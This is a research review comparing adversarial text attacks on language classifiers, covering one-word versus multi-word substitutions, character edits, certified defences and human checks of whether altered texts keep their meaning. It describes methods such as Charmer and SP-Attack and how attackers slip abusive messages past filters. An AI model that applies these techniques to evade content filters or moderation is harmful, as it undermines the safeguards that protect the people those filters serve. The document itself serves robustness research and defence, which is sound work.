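A verifier can handle this box the same way it handles Zhang and colleagues' ℓ∞ ball, but the box's position and shape depend on the substitutes. For the list "good", "great" and "excellent" in the two-dimensional example, the box spans 0.50 to 0.58 in one dimension and 0.15 to 0.20 in the other. It contains all three words but not "bad". The square that reaches "excellent" with ε = 0.08 has 6.4 times the area.

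Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, object that boxes still contain too much unnecessary space, and that the excess can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. They use the convex hull instead, which contains every weighted average of the substitutes' embeddings:

$$\Big\{\sum_{w \in L_t} a_w \, v(w) : a_w \ge 0,\; \sum_{w \in L_t} a_w = 1\Big\}$$

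This is the smallest convex set that contains them all. In the example it is a thin triangle with less than a tenth of the box's area.

Dong and colleagues used each shape to train LSTM classifiers on film reviews, then attacked the classifiers by substituting words. The table gives accuracy under a genetic algorithm attack and under PWWS, which replaces words with synonyms from a dictionary.

| Training | Genetic attack | PWWS |
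|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Noise within an ℓ2 ball | 20.1% | 11.7% |
| Boxes around substitutes | 64.7% | 59.6% |
| Convex hulls of substitutes | 79.0% | 77.1% |

Training against noise in a ball gave little protection against real substitutions. This suggests that a classifier can learn to resist small changes to its embeddings and still be easy to fool with real words. It isn't a direct test of Zhang and colleagues' approach, because the ball limited the total noise over the whole text, and the training methods differed in more than the shape they used.

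The hull's shape doesn't fully explain its advantage either. Most points in the hull don't correspond to any word, so Dong and colleagues add a term that steers the simulated attacker towards actual substitutes. In one of their tests, removing that term lowered accuracy under PWWS from 75.7% to 61.6%.

### Limits on changed words and on edits

A simpler threat model limits the Hamming distance, which is the number of words that differ, to $k$ and allows any change to those words. It covers DeepWordBug with $k$ = 30 and BERT-Attack with $k$ equal to 40% of the words. It doesn't require a list of substitutes or a choice of distance in embedding space.

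The attacker may replace a word with any other, so the set of allowed texts grows quickly with the number of changes. With a vocabulary of 50,265 entries, a 38-word news item has about 1.8 × 10¹² versions with exactly two changed words. Many of them are nonsense, and some reverse the meaning. If changing "now" to "not" turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one, a classifier that is robust to any one-word change ($k$ = 1) must give both reviews the same label and so get one wrong.

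A limit on substitutions also does not cover added or deleted words. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) point out in *CERT-ED* that inserting a single word is enough to escape a guarantee that covers only substitutions. They limit edit distance instead, which allows the attacker up to a fixed number of insertions, deletions and substitutions.

DeepWordBug limits the number of character edits, whereas Huang and colleagues count word edits in their experiments. Changing "heart" to "hexrt" counts as one edit by either measure, but changing it to "soul" counts as five character edits and only one word edit. A guarantee for a few character edits may therefore cover typing errors but leave out most of BERT-Attack's replacements.

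Huang and colleagues also keep the attacker's tokens separate from the classifier's. They divide the text at spaces to count edits, and the classifier can then split the words in any way. Changing "film" to "fxlm" counts as one substitution, even if the classifier reads the result as two tokens.

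## Success rates with one changed token and with several

Zhang and colleagues focus on multi-frame attacks because they think that changing one token often fails, but they don't measure how often. None of their experiments compares changing one token with changing several on the same classifier.

The closest they come is a test of two methods, adapted from POPQORN and *Cert-RNN*, that train a recurrent network to withstand noise in one token. They attacked the trained networks with PGD, which could add noise to every token. On film reviews, a small network with ordinary training was 26.46% accurate under this attack, while the two trained against one-token noise were 4.45% and 1.69% accurate. All three had scored 75% to 76% on unaltered reviews. The POPQORN version did worse than ordinary training in 10 of 12 such comparisons.

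Training with noise in one token did not protect the networks against noise in all tokens, and may even have done harm. But without a one-frame attack on the same networks, we can't tell how much of the damage came from changing several tokens.

### When more changes must help

Let $A_k$ be the set of texts an attacker can produce with at most $k$ changes, and let $L(x')$ be the score of the best wrong class minus the score of the correct one. Every text in $A_1$ is also in $A_2$, so

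$$\max_{x' \in A_1} L(x') \le \max_{x' \in A_2} L(x')$$

An attacker who tests every permitted text therefore can't do worse with two changes than with one. This holds only if the rules for each change stay the same. If a one-word attacker can use any word in the dictionary and a two-word attacker can use only synonyms, neither attacker's set of permitted texts contains the other's, and the one-word attacker may well do better.

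Most attackers can't test every altered version of a text. A 20-word review with ten substitutes per word has 200 versions with one replacement and 19,000 with exactly two. An attacker with 200 queries can test every version with one replacement. If the attacker instead picks at random from all 19,200, the queries cover about 1% of them and may miss the one that fools the classifier.

Greedy and ranked searches can similarly fail with several changes where one would succeed. Suppose the only single-word replacement that changes the label is at the word ranked seventh. An exhaustive one-word search finds it, but an attack restricted to the three top-ranked words never tries it and may fail even after changing all three.

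DeepWordBug can also undo a successful attack by changing more tokens, because it never checks the label. BERT-Attack works down a fixed list of words and stops at the first success. Raising r, the share of words it may change, only adds attempts at the end of the list, so its success rate can't fall if it has enough queries.

### DeepWordBug with smaller budgets

Gao and colleagues plotted classifier accuracy on AG's News against DeepWordBug's edit budget B. Accuracy fell as B rose, and they note that the attack already fooled the classifier on many texts at B = 5, though they give no figure. Five one-letter edits can change at most five words, about 12% of an average article in that dataset, so much of the attack's success doesn't seem to depend on misspelling most of the article.

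Because DeepWordBug always uses its whole edit budget, the curve doesn't show how many edits each text needed. The curve can also hide large differences between classes. In another test, the attack reduced accuracy on negative texts to 20% while accuracy on positive texts was still 60%. Gao and colleagues suggest that this may be because the unknown token is biased towards one class, as in the Enron emails.

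### One misspelled letter, then two

*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) provides a much more direct comparison. Its attacker may swap two neighbouring letters, drop a letter, add one, or replace one with a letter next to it on the keyboard. The attacker may not change the first or last letter of a word, and may not edit stop words or words of fewer than four letters.

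The one-edit search tried every permitted change, so its result is exact for this set of edits. The two-edit search kept the single edit that left the classifier least confident, then tried every permitted edit in the remaining words. This search is greedy, so a full search over pairs might succeed more often.

The table gives their results on sentences from film reviews. The success rates follow from the accuracies.

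| Classifier and its input | Accuracy, no edit | One edit | Two edits | Success rate, one edit | Success rate, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, pieces of words | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% | 49% | 73% |
| LSTM, whole words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% | 26% | 49% |
| LSTM, characters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% | 54% | 80% |
| LSTM, words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% | 30% | 56% |

A second edit often works where the first fails. With BERT, the first edit fools the classifier on 49% of the texts it had classified correctly, and the second fools it on 46% of the rest. With the whole-word LSTM, the shares are 26% and 31%. The second edit has a similar success rate even though the easiest texts are already gone, probably because the first edit weakened the correct prediction on many of the others without changing the label.

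BERT's accuracy also fell on a second task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. On 200 pairs, it dropped from 89.0% to 60.0% with one edit and to 31.0% with two, or 29 points per edit.

These are counts of misspelled words, and they match token counts only for the whole-word LSTM. BERT may split a misspelled word into several tokens, so a one-letter edit can change more than one token.

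BERT is easier to fool than the whole-word LSTM, even though it can still use the rest of a misspelled word. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to the number of different inputs the attacker can produce. For the LSTM, nearly every misspelling of "beautiful" becomes the same unknown token, so trying another rarely helps the attacker. BERT receives a different input for each misspelling, so the attacker can try them all and keep the most damaging one. Adding letters produces the most variety and accounts for almost all the damage. After one edit, BERT's accuracy was 46.2% when the attacker could only add letters, compared with 64.1% when the attacker could only swap letters.

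### What word recognition recovers

Pruthi and colleagues' defence is a separate network that predicts the intended words before the text reaches the classifier. Its input for each word is the first letter, the last letter, and a count of each letter in between, regardless of order. Swapping two inner letters doesn't change this input, so the swap doesn't help the attacker.

Sometimes the network can't identify a word. Pruthi and colleagues tried passing such words on unchanged, asking a second network trained on more text, and putting in a neutral word such as "a". The neutral word worked best for BERT:

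| Defence for BERT | No edit | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Training on successful attacks | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Ordinary spelling corrector | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Word recognition, unknown words unchanged | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Word recognition, second network | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Word recognition, neutral word | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

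With the neutral word in place, the defence also reduces the attacker's gain from a second edit from 21 points to 7.

The most accurate recogniser wasn't the most robust. The version with a second network got 6.9% of words wrong, compared with 10.6% for the neutral-word version. But for classifiers such as BERT, the neutral-word version turned the misspellings of a word into fewer distinct inputs (11.3% of the number of misspellings, compared with 14.7% for the version with a second network). An attacker who can search through every misspelling benefits from having more distinct inputs to try, so it can be better to replace a word with a neutral one than to pass on many versions of it.

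### Strict limits on each replaced word

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, show how much the outcome depends on which changes the rules allow. HotFlip is a white-box attack that uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing one character with another. If $J$ is the classifier's loss, which rises as the prediction gets worse, the estimated gain from changing character $a$ to character $b$ at a given position is

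$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

where $x^{(a)}$ is the input that tells the network whether the character there is $a$. One pass forward and one pass back through the network give the estimate for every possible replacement.

HotFlip uses beam search to combine several changes. It keeps the ten most promising partly altered texts, computes new gradients for each, and adds one more change. Greedy search keeps only one text, so it can't recover from a poor first choice. Beam search did better than greedy search in the tests on AG's News, especially when the attacker needed the classifier to be confident in the wrong label.

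HotFlip succeeded on 98.16% of AG's News texts against a character-level classifier when it could change at most 10% of the characters in a text. On average, it changed 4.18% of the characters to make the classifier choose a wrong label with a confidence of 0.5.

Ebrahimi and colleagues then replaced whole words under much tighter rules. Each replacement had to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original and be the same part of speech. They excluded stop words and other forms of the same word. With one or two replacements, they could fool a film-review classifier on only 41 texts, about 2% of those it had labelled correctly. In one of these, they replaced "good" with "terrific" in an otherwise very unfavourable sentence.

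In Pruthi and colleagues' tests on sentences from the same collection of reviews, a single misspelled letter made their whole-word LSTM misclassify 26% of the texts it had previously classified correctly. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the classifiers were different and HotFlip relies on gradient estimates that can be poor for whole words. Still, a second change helped little when the attacker had to stay so close to the original words.

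### A better search with fewer edits

Charmer, a character-level attack, tests many more edits than DeepWordBug does. It can insert, delete or replace any character, including spaces (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*). The review "this film has a special place in my heart" has 41 characters, which gives 83 places for an edit (the characters, the gaps between them and the two ends). With 26 letters and the space, at most 2,324 texts are one edit away and about 5.5 million are two edits away.

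Charmer avoids most of this work:

1. It puts a space at each place in turn, or removes the space if there is one, and records how far the classifier moves towards a wrong label.
2. It keeps the few places where this has the most effect and tries every character there.
3. It makes the best edit it has found and stops if the label has changed. Otherwise it ranks all the places again.

Charmer recomputes its ranking after each edit to account for earlier changes, which neither DeepWordBug nor BERT-Attack does. It also compares the correct class with the strongest wrong class, whereas BERT-Attack scores a replacement by the correct class alone.

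The table shows some of the results against a BERT classifier on AG's News. The number of edits is the average edit distance, in characters, between the original and altered texts.

| Attack | Attack success rate | Average number of character edits |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 29.90% | 20.66 |
| DeepWordBug | 60.51% | 11.75 |
| TextFooler | 78.98% | 53.18 |
| Pruthi and colleagues' attack | 90.02% | 6.25 |
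| Charmer | 98.51% | 3.68 |

Across these attacks, more edits did not go with a higher success rate. DeepWordBug made about three times as many edits as Charmer and fooled the classifier far less often. A careful search can achieve more with three or four edits than a careless one can with 12, although each attack might still do worse with a smaller budget.

BERT-Attack's 29.90% success rate is also far below the figure of about 89% that Li and colleagues reported on the same dataset. Different settings could well explain the gap, since they vary a lot between versions of the attack.

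Even Charmer often needed more than one edit. It averaged 3.68 edits, with an accompanying figure of 3.08. If that figure is a standard deviation, at least 43% of the altered texts must contain more than one edit, because a larger share of one-edit texts would require a larger standard deviation for the same average.

Charmer is a serious problem for defences like word recognition. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that these defences assume an attacker who follows certain rules, such as never adding or removing a space. Against one such defence, the attack's success rate was 0.96% with all the rules and as much as 98.09% when they removed one. Training a classifier against token-level attacks raised the success rate of character-level attacks by 3.32 points.

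On AG's News, the attack also fooled RoBERTa, a later model of the same kind as BERT, on 96.88% of texts with an average of 3.73 edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also report success rates above 95% against two large language models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, which they used as classifiers by placing each text inside an instruction to label it. So the weakness extends beyond small models trained for one task. But Llama 2 and Vicuna date from 2023, and current models are far more capable, so the result is weak evidence about how current models would handle the same misspellings.

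### How many successes need only one word

*Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that attacks do not need to change several words. Xu and colleagues ran three multi-word attacks, TextFooler, BAE and CLARE, against BERT classifiers on two datasets, AG's News and MR, a collection of film reviews that average 32 words. They then counted how many of the successful adversarial texts differed from the original by a single word.

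Multiplying this share by the overall success rate gives the percentage of all correctly labelled texts that each attack fooled with one word:

| Attack and dataset | Overall success rate | Share of successes with one changed word | Success with one word |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, AG's News | 65.2% | 17.0% | 11% |
| TextFooler, MR | 72.4% | 49.2% | 36% |
| BAE, AG's News | 19.3% | 35.8% | 7% |
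| BAE, MR | 41.3% | 66.6% | 28% |
| CLARE, AG's News | 84.4% | 38.6% | 33% |
| CLARE, MR | 90.0% | 66.2% | 60% |

Allowing these attacks to change several words raises their success rate. TextFooler's success rate on AG's News is nearly six times as high as it would be if only one-word successes counted, and on MR it is twice as high. The increase is probably larger on AG's News because a news article usually contains several words that give away its topic, while a short review may depend on one or two words of praise or complaint.

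But the last column understates how often changing one word is enough to change the label. TextFooler, for example, tries replacements for the top-ranked word first. If none of them changes the label, it normally keeps the best one and moves to the next word, so every later attempt has at least two changed words. It could miss a replacement for a lower-ranked word that would have worked by itself.

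### Two measures of what one word can do

Xu and colleagues therefore asked how many words could change each label at all. For a text $i$ and a word $w$, let $a_{i,w}$ be 1 if putting $w$ in place of some word in the text changes the predicted label, and 0 if it never does. With $N$ correctly labelled texts, the flip capability of the word is

$$\kappa(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_{i,w}$$

This is the share of texts that the word can push into a wrong class. The robustness of the classifier is the share of all pairs of text and word for which the label never changes. If the vocabulary is $V$,

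$$\rho = \frac{1}{N|V|}\sum_{i,w} (1 - a_{i,w}) = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{w \in V}\kappa(w)$$

So ρ is one minus the average flip capability. Here is an invented example with four texts and a vocabulary of three words:

| | "online" | "striker" | "table" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | Label changes | No change | No change |
| Text 2 | Label changes | No change | No change |
| Text 3 | No change | Label changes | No change |
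| Text 4 | No change | No change | No change |
| κ | 50% | 25% | 0% |

A classifier can have a high ρ even when the attack success rate is also high. Here the average κ is 25%, so ρ is 75%, but an attacker can fool the classifier on three of the four texts because changing one suitable word in each is enough.

Real classifiers show the same pattern. Xu and colleagues tried every word at every position, which took 197 hours on a GPU for AG's News and 115 for MR. They found that ρ was 90.9% for AG's News and 83.8% for MR, so the average word could change the label of 9.1% of the news articles and 16.2% of the reviews. With a vocabulary of about 30,000 entries, this means that an average of about 2,700 words could change an article's label and about 4,900 could change a review's. The strongest 0.1% of words could each change the label of at least 38.7% of the articles or 49.4% of the reviews.

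Some of these changes shouldn't count against the classifier. Both κ and ρ ignore meaning, so replacing "good" with "terrible" in a short review counts as a flip even when the new label is correct. An accurate classifier therefore can't reach a ρ of 100%. But thousands of different words are unlikely to each change the actual topic of a news article.

### Finding the strongest words

Trying every word is too slow for an attack, since a 30-word text has about 900,000 one-word versions. Xu and colleagues use gradients to decide which ones to test. They mask the word at position $k$, which gives a text $s_k$, and estimate the log-probability of the correct class $y$ if word $w$ filled the gap:

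$$u_w^{(k)} = \log f(y \mid s_k) + g_k \cdot (e_w - e_{\text{mask}})$$

Here $f(y \mid s_k)$ is the classifier's probability for the correct class, $e_w$ and $e_{\text{mask}}$ are embeddings, and $g_k$ is the gradient of the log-probability at the masked position. The classifier processes each masked text only once, and a quick multiplication then covers the entire vocabulary.

The search tests the replacements with the lowest estimates first. After a fixed number of failures in a row, it switches to words that have already fooled the classifier on many other texts of the same class. Because the search can miss flips, it may underestimate κ and overestimate ρ, but never the reverse.

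SP-Attack creates candidates by placing each of the 50 words with the highest κ at every position in the text. An AG's News article of average length, 43 words, gives 2,150 candidates. SP-Attack tests these in random order until it finds 50 that change the label or has tested them all, then picks the successful candidate with the best combination of similarity and fluency.

An attacker needs the model's parameters to compute the gradients, so SP-Attack isn't fully black-box. But the list of words doesn't depend on the text being attacked. Xu and colleagues suggest that an insider could leak the list, and anyone with access to the classifier's outputs could then use it.

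### Why one word can match several

SP-Attack fooled BERT on 82.7% of AG's News texts and 93.5% of MR reviews by changing just one word. CLARE, which can change several words, reached 84.4% and 90.0%. SP-Attack's success rate was at least 73% on every combination of four datasets and two classifiers (BERT and a smaller version of it), and it beat the best multi-word attack on four of the eight combinations.

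The number of candidates per position doesn't explain this, since SP-Attack tries 50 words and TextFooler considers up to 50 for each word it attacks. But TextFooler's candidates are near-synonyms with the same part of speech, while SP-Attack can put any of its 50 words at any position. SP-Attack also tries every position, instead of using a ranking of the words to choose positions.

SP-Attack has no ε, the distance limit in Zhang and colleagues' threat model, so it can pick a word that lies far away in the most harmful direction. In the earlier five-token example, moving the best token alone by 0.2 was enough to change the label, so an attacker with no distance limit doesn't need to change the other four.

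The success criterion in this comparison also favours attacks that change few tokens. Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the Universal Sentence Encoder gives the old and new texts a similarity above 0.8. Each further replacement tends to lower that score, so the threshold limits the total change to the text. As in the linear example, such a limit reduces the advantage of spreading the change over several tokens. The threshold may be one reason why TextFooler's success rate on AG's News is only 65.2%, compared with about 87% in Li and colleagues' tests.

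The claim that one token isn't enough holds for attackers who must keep every change small. Under HotFlip's strict rules for replacing words, almost no attacks succeeded with one or two changes, and TextFooler usually needed several synonym substitutions on news articles. The claim doesn't hold for an attacker who can use any word, as long as the result still counts as the same text, which a similarity score can only roughly check.

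### Training against single words

Xu and colleagues also used one-word changes to train more robust classifiers. In half of each training batch, they replaced one word per text with the most harmful word according to the gradient. The other half was a mixture of original texts, texts with random replacements, and texts with words typical of another class.

This reduced SP-Attack's success rate against BERT from 82.7% to 33.7% on AG's News and from 93.5% to 61.8% on MR. Across all four datasets, the success rate fell by an average of 30.4 points for BERT and 21.2 for the smaller model, with little effect on normal accuracy. Success rates remained high, however. On a hate-speech dataset, the training raised BERT's estimated ρ on the test texts from 71.4% to 92.5%, but SP-Attack still fooled it 64.4% of the time.

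The training also helped against TextFooler, BAE and CLARE, which may change several words. Their success rates fell by a clear margin when only one-word successes were counted, and fell in 20 of 24 cases when multi-word successes were included. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that networks trained against noise in one token usually did worse than ordinary ones when noise could affect every token.

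The size of the changes may explain the difference. Training a classifier to give the right answer when any one word is replaced with a misleading one favors relying on several words at once, which also makes the classifier harder to fool with two or three replacements. Training with slight noise in one embedding does not have this effect. This explanation is only a guess until someone trains the same classifier both ways, because the two projects used different networks, training methods and attacks.

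## Whether the altered texts still mean the same

A measured success rate can include cases where the attack turned "a good film" into "a bad film" and the classifier correctly changed its label. Each further replacement could also change the meaning, so the higher success rates that come with more replacements may overstate what the attacker gains.

A replacement can also change the meaning without changing the label. "A good comedy" doesn't mean quite the same as "a good film", but both are positive. Studies that ask people whether the meaning is the same therefore report much worse results than studies that ask for the label.

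### Ways to check the meaning

An attack may try hundreds of candidates per text, so most checks are automatic. The most common is a minimum similarity score from a model such as the Universal Sentence Encoder. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, note that this encoder's scores have a correlation of 0.782 with human ratings on a standard benchmark. That is fairly good for ordinary sentence pairs, but "a good film" and "a bad film" may still score as similar because they differ by only one word. *destroR* (2025), a paper on attacking Bangla text classifiers, acknowledges that its encoder can overrate the similarity of very short texts and that no human annotators have checked its results.

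Perplexity can expose a garbled sentence, but it may not reveal a change in meaning, because "a bad film" is as ordinary a phrase as "a good film". It is an especially weak check on BERT-Attack, which takes its candidate replacements from the words a language model rates as likely. A grammar checker such as LanguageTool can also miss the change, since "a bad film" breaks none of its thousands of handwritten rules.

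Human raters can also miss changes in meaning. When Hauser and colleagues first tested their questionnaire on Amazon Mechanical Turk, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning. The workers may have been judging whether both words fit the sentence, and the researchers added a note explaining how that differs from preserving meaning. Morris and colleagues also warn against asking how "similar" two texts are, because people may call them similar when only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed.

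These choices can decide whether an attack looks good. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) altered scientific papers to mislead language models that review them. BERT-Attack changed about 14% of the text, yet the automatic similarity score was 0.98, and the study describes most of the changes as preserving the meaning. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2023) found that four common substitution methods produce many invalid replacements, and that the usual checks on meaning and grammar miss many of them.

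### BERT-Attack's own human study

To test their attack, Li and colleagues had three annotators label 100 original and 100 altered texts for each of two tasks, IMDB reviews and MNLI sentence pairs. The annotators saw the texts in a shuffled mix, and the majority decided each label.

On IMDB, the annotators correctly labeled 91% of the original texts and 85% of the altered ones. With 100 texts in each group, chance could explain that gap. On MNLI, their accuracy fell from 90% to 70%, which is too large a drop for chance to explain.

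The MNLI result means that the reported success rates are too high. Judged by the classifier's labels alone, attacks on premises succeeded 86% of the time and attacks on hypotheses 91%. People gave the expected label to only 78% as many altered pairs as original ones (70 divided by 90). If only 78% of the successes are genuine, the rates fall to about 67% and 71%. This correction is rough because the sample is small and a pair that confuses people doesn't necessarily have a new right answer.

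Li and colleagues attribute the fall to the fact that people wrote each MNLI hypothesis to go with a given premise. The two sentences therefore share many words, and replacing a shared word makes the pair harder to judge. Suppose the premise is "She bought a boat" and the hypothesis is "She owns a boat". If the attack changes the premise to "She bought a house", the hypothesis no longer follows. The explanation is plausible, but it implies that some of the classifier's apparent errors were correct answers for the altered pairs.

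The annotators also scored meaning from 1 to 5, and the altered texts scored almost as high as the originals (3.9 against 4.1 on IMDB, 3.7 against 3.9 on MNLI). The originals were scored too, so the annotators presumably rated how much sense each text made by itself. An altered review could therefore score well even if it said the opposite of the original. In one of the paper's examples, "I highly recommend it" became "I inordinately recommend it", which is still praise but not something many reviewers would write.

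### What independent raters found

Hauser and colleagues collected 100 replacements from each of four attacks and showed them to workers with a few words of context. The workers rated how strongly they agreed that the change preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). BERT-Attack's replacements averaged 2.55, between "disagree" and "somewhat disagree".

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a larger study with 378 participants and nine attacks that replace words. The texts were film and business reviews of at most 50 words. Participants saw original and altered texts one at a time, without knowing which was which, and decided whether each was positive or negative. They correctly labelled 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered texts.

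Four attacks appear in both studies:

| Attack | Replacements that raters at least "somewhat agreed" preserve the meaning (Hauser and colleagues) | Altered texts that participants labelled correctly (Dyrmishi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 13% | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | 71.1% |
| BAE | 3% | 55.4% |

The attacks rank in the same order in both studies. The percentages differ so much mainly because many replacements change the meaning but not the sentiment. For a sentiment classifier, the second column is the fairer test, and by that measure most of BERT-Attack's texts are legitimate. TextFooler's result doesn't differ significantly from the result for the original texts. BAE's is close to the 50% that participants would get by guessing.

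A high similarity score guarantees little. BAE requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.936, the strictest threshold of the four, yet its replacements got the worst ratings.

BERT-Attack did worse here than in Li and colleagues' test on IMDB, where the annotators judged 85% of the altered texts correctly. Dyrmishi and colleagues used much shorter reviews, in which one misleading word matters more. Both independent studies used TextAttack's version of the attack, whose lenient settings may explain some of the bad replacements.

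A more recent human evaluation found much worse results. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that takes replacements from a masked language model and can also remove words. Human evaluators judged that 7% of its altered texts kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. According to the paper, antonyms and loosely related replacements probably caused many of the changes in meaning, and removing words probably produced much of the nonsense. All of the texts came from a fact-checking dataset, where replacing a name or a number can make a true claim false. Most also targeted a classifier trained to resist attacks, which may have required more drastic changes.

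### Success under stricter checks

Morris and colleagues measured how much of TextFooler's success depends on lenient rules. Human raters gave its changes an average of 3.28 on a five-point scale, where 4 means they agree that the meaning is the same. The researchers then used human ratings to raise the minimum similarity between the old and new words from 0.5 to 0.9, and between the old and new texts from about 0.88 to 0.98. They also rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error. With these rules, the average ratings on three datasets rose to between 3.94 and 4.18.

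Hauser and colleagues made a milder change to BERT-Attack, which was to require a word similarity of at least 0.5. The table shows how far the success rates fell:

| Attack and dataset | Usual rules | Stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| TextFooler, Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| TextFooler, film-review sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| TextFooler, SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| TextFooler, MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% |
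| BERT-Attack, AG's News | 79.4% | 20.7% |
| BERT-Attack, Yelp | 93.5% | 49.5% |

The word-similarity rule accounts for most of the fall in TextFooler's success rates. Removing only that rule raised them to between 53% and 87%, while removing only the grammar check raised them by less than two points.

These lower figures only roughly measure how often an attack can succeed fairly. Hauser and colleagues object that thresholds as high as 0.9 and 0.98 also exclude replacements that people accept. Participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study gave the right label to 86% of TextFooler's texts, so the true rate for short reviews is probably well above 10%, at least if the attacker only has to preserve the label. An attacker who must keep the meaning nearly identical has far fewer options.

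*AtomEval* (2026) found a similar gap in fact-checking. In one case, attacks that rewrote claims fooled a BERT classifier 90.03% of the time. A fluency filter lowered this only to 89.43%, but checking whether the claim still stated the same facts lowered it to 15.11%. These attacks rewrite claims more freely than BERT-Attack does, so the drop may not be the same size for BERT-Attack.

### Whether more changes do more harm

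Hauser and colleagues point out that TextFooler's similarity check compares each new version of a text with the previous version instead of the original. When the attack changes several words, small losses can add up, so similarity to the original can fall well below the threshold even though every step passes the check. When they kept the same thresholds but always compared with the original, the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG's News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

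They also estimated how many complete texts are valid, which they define as having only acceptable replacements. If a share $p$ of single replacements is acceptable and the replacements are independent, a text with $i$ of them is valid with probability $p^i$. For BERT-Attack, with $p$ = 0.07, this probability is 7% for one replacement, 0.5% for two and 0.03% for three. Averaged over the number of words the attack changed, the estimate is below 2%.

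The formula makes the estimate fall with each extra word, so the decline isn't evidence that validity falls this way in practice. Hauser and colleagues think the estimate is too high, because readers are less likely to accept several changes together. But acceptable replacements may tend to occur in the same texts, and then more texts would be valid than the formula predicts.

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested texts with up to 40% of the words changed and found no correlation between the amount of change and whether participants chose the right label. But texts with more changes looked more suspicious, were less clear and kept less of the original meaning.

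Further changes damage the meaning but not the label, possibly because an attack that succeeds with a single word may have found one that really does reverse the sentiment, while an attack that needs five words may have used weaker ones. BAE and CLARE fit this explanation. In Xu and colleagues' count, about two-thirds of BAE's successes on film reviews changed only one word, and CLARE's share was almost the same. The two attacks' texts also tied for the lowest share of right labels. However, two attacks are thin evidence, and the word counts come from a different experiment.

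Li and colleagues' human study also shows that, across tasks, the number of changed words is a poor guide to how much human accuracy falls. BERT-Attack changed about nine words per IMDB review and only one or two per MNLI pair, yet accuracy fell by 6 points on IMDB and 20 on MNLI.

Dyrmishi and colleagues' finding that people reported fewer grammatical errors in texts with more changes may come from a mistake in the analysis. Participants answered the question "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "yes" means that they saw no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as an error, that would also explain why participants seemed less suspicious of ungrammatical texts, and why BERT-Attack appeared to have the fewest errors when people saw its texts alone but the most when they compared them with the originals. The comparison with the originals used a different question and doesn't have this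 problem. There, people said that the attacks had introduced errors in 40.6% of the texts, while LanguageTool found errors in 17.7%.

### Misspellings

DeepWordBug's misspellings are obvious, but readers can usually still recognise the intended word. Morris and colleagues argue that misspellings preserve the meaning as long as readers can correct them, and that a few may not arouse suspicion. Dyrmishi and colleagues left character-level attacks out of their study because people notice them easily and a spelling checker can often reverse them.

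Neither group measured how well people read DeepWordBug's texts, and Gao and colleagues included no human evaluation, so DeepWordBug's success rates have no correction like the one for BERT-Attack on MNLI. A few misspellings in a long review should do little harm, but 30 edits in a 40-word news item may lead some readers to give up or guess wrong.

*Breaking the Reviewer* calls DeepWordBug's edits "minimal, often imperceptible", but the attack changed less than 1% of the text in that paper's experiments. An edit that is easy to miss in a full scientific paper would stand out in a one-sentence review.

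### Attackers who don't need to go unnoticed

Participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study thought a computer had altered 60.3% of the attacked texts, compared with 21.4% of the originals. *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) questions whether a real attacker cares if readers notice the changes. Someone who posts abuse wants to get past the filter and be understood, and an obviously altered message can do both. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) had already argued that security is a weak reason for studying only attackers who make small changes.

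Chen and colleagues illustrate the point with an offensive message that mentions a toaster. PWWS replaced "toaster" with "wassailer", which makes the message hard to follow. To imitate a real user, they put a space inside the swear word and added "peace peace peace" at the end, which looks strange but leaves the insult intact.

Their argument answers the objection that people notice the changes, but it doesn't defend an attack that changes what the text says. They rank preserving the malicious meaning as a top priority, along with fooling the filter and making few queries, and treat small changes and good writing as secondary. On this view, DeepWordBug's visible misspellings are less of a problem than BERT-Attack's fluent replacements when those change the meaning.

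The argument fits abuse best. It also fits illegal copies of documents, since Morris and colleagues note that readers may know about the changes and not care. It fits less well when the attacker has to win the reader's trust. Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news work better when they are fluent and look natural. A student trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker also needs correct grammar.

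An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed can make many more changes. When Chen and colleagues raised a DeepWordBug setting from 5 to 25, which probably controls the number of misspelled words, the attack's success rate on offensive tweets rose from 56.4% to 85.4%. BERT-Attack reached 56.8% and needed over six times as many queries. But on a collection of spam and legitimate emails, none of the methods they tested succeeded more than 2.2% of the time, and on unreliable news articles the best result was 7.2%.

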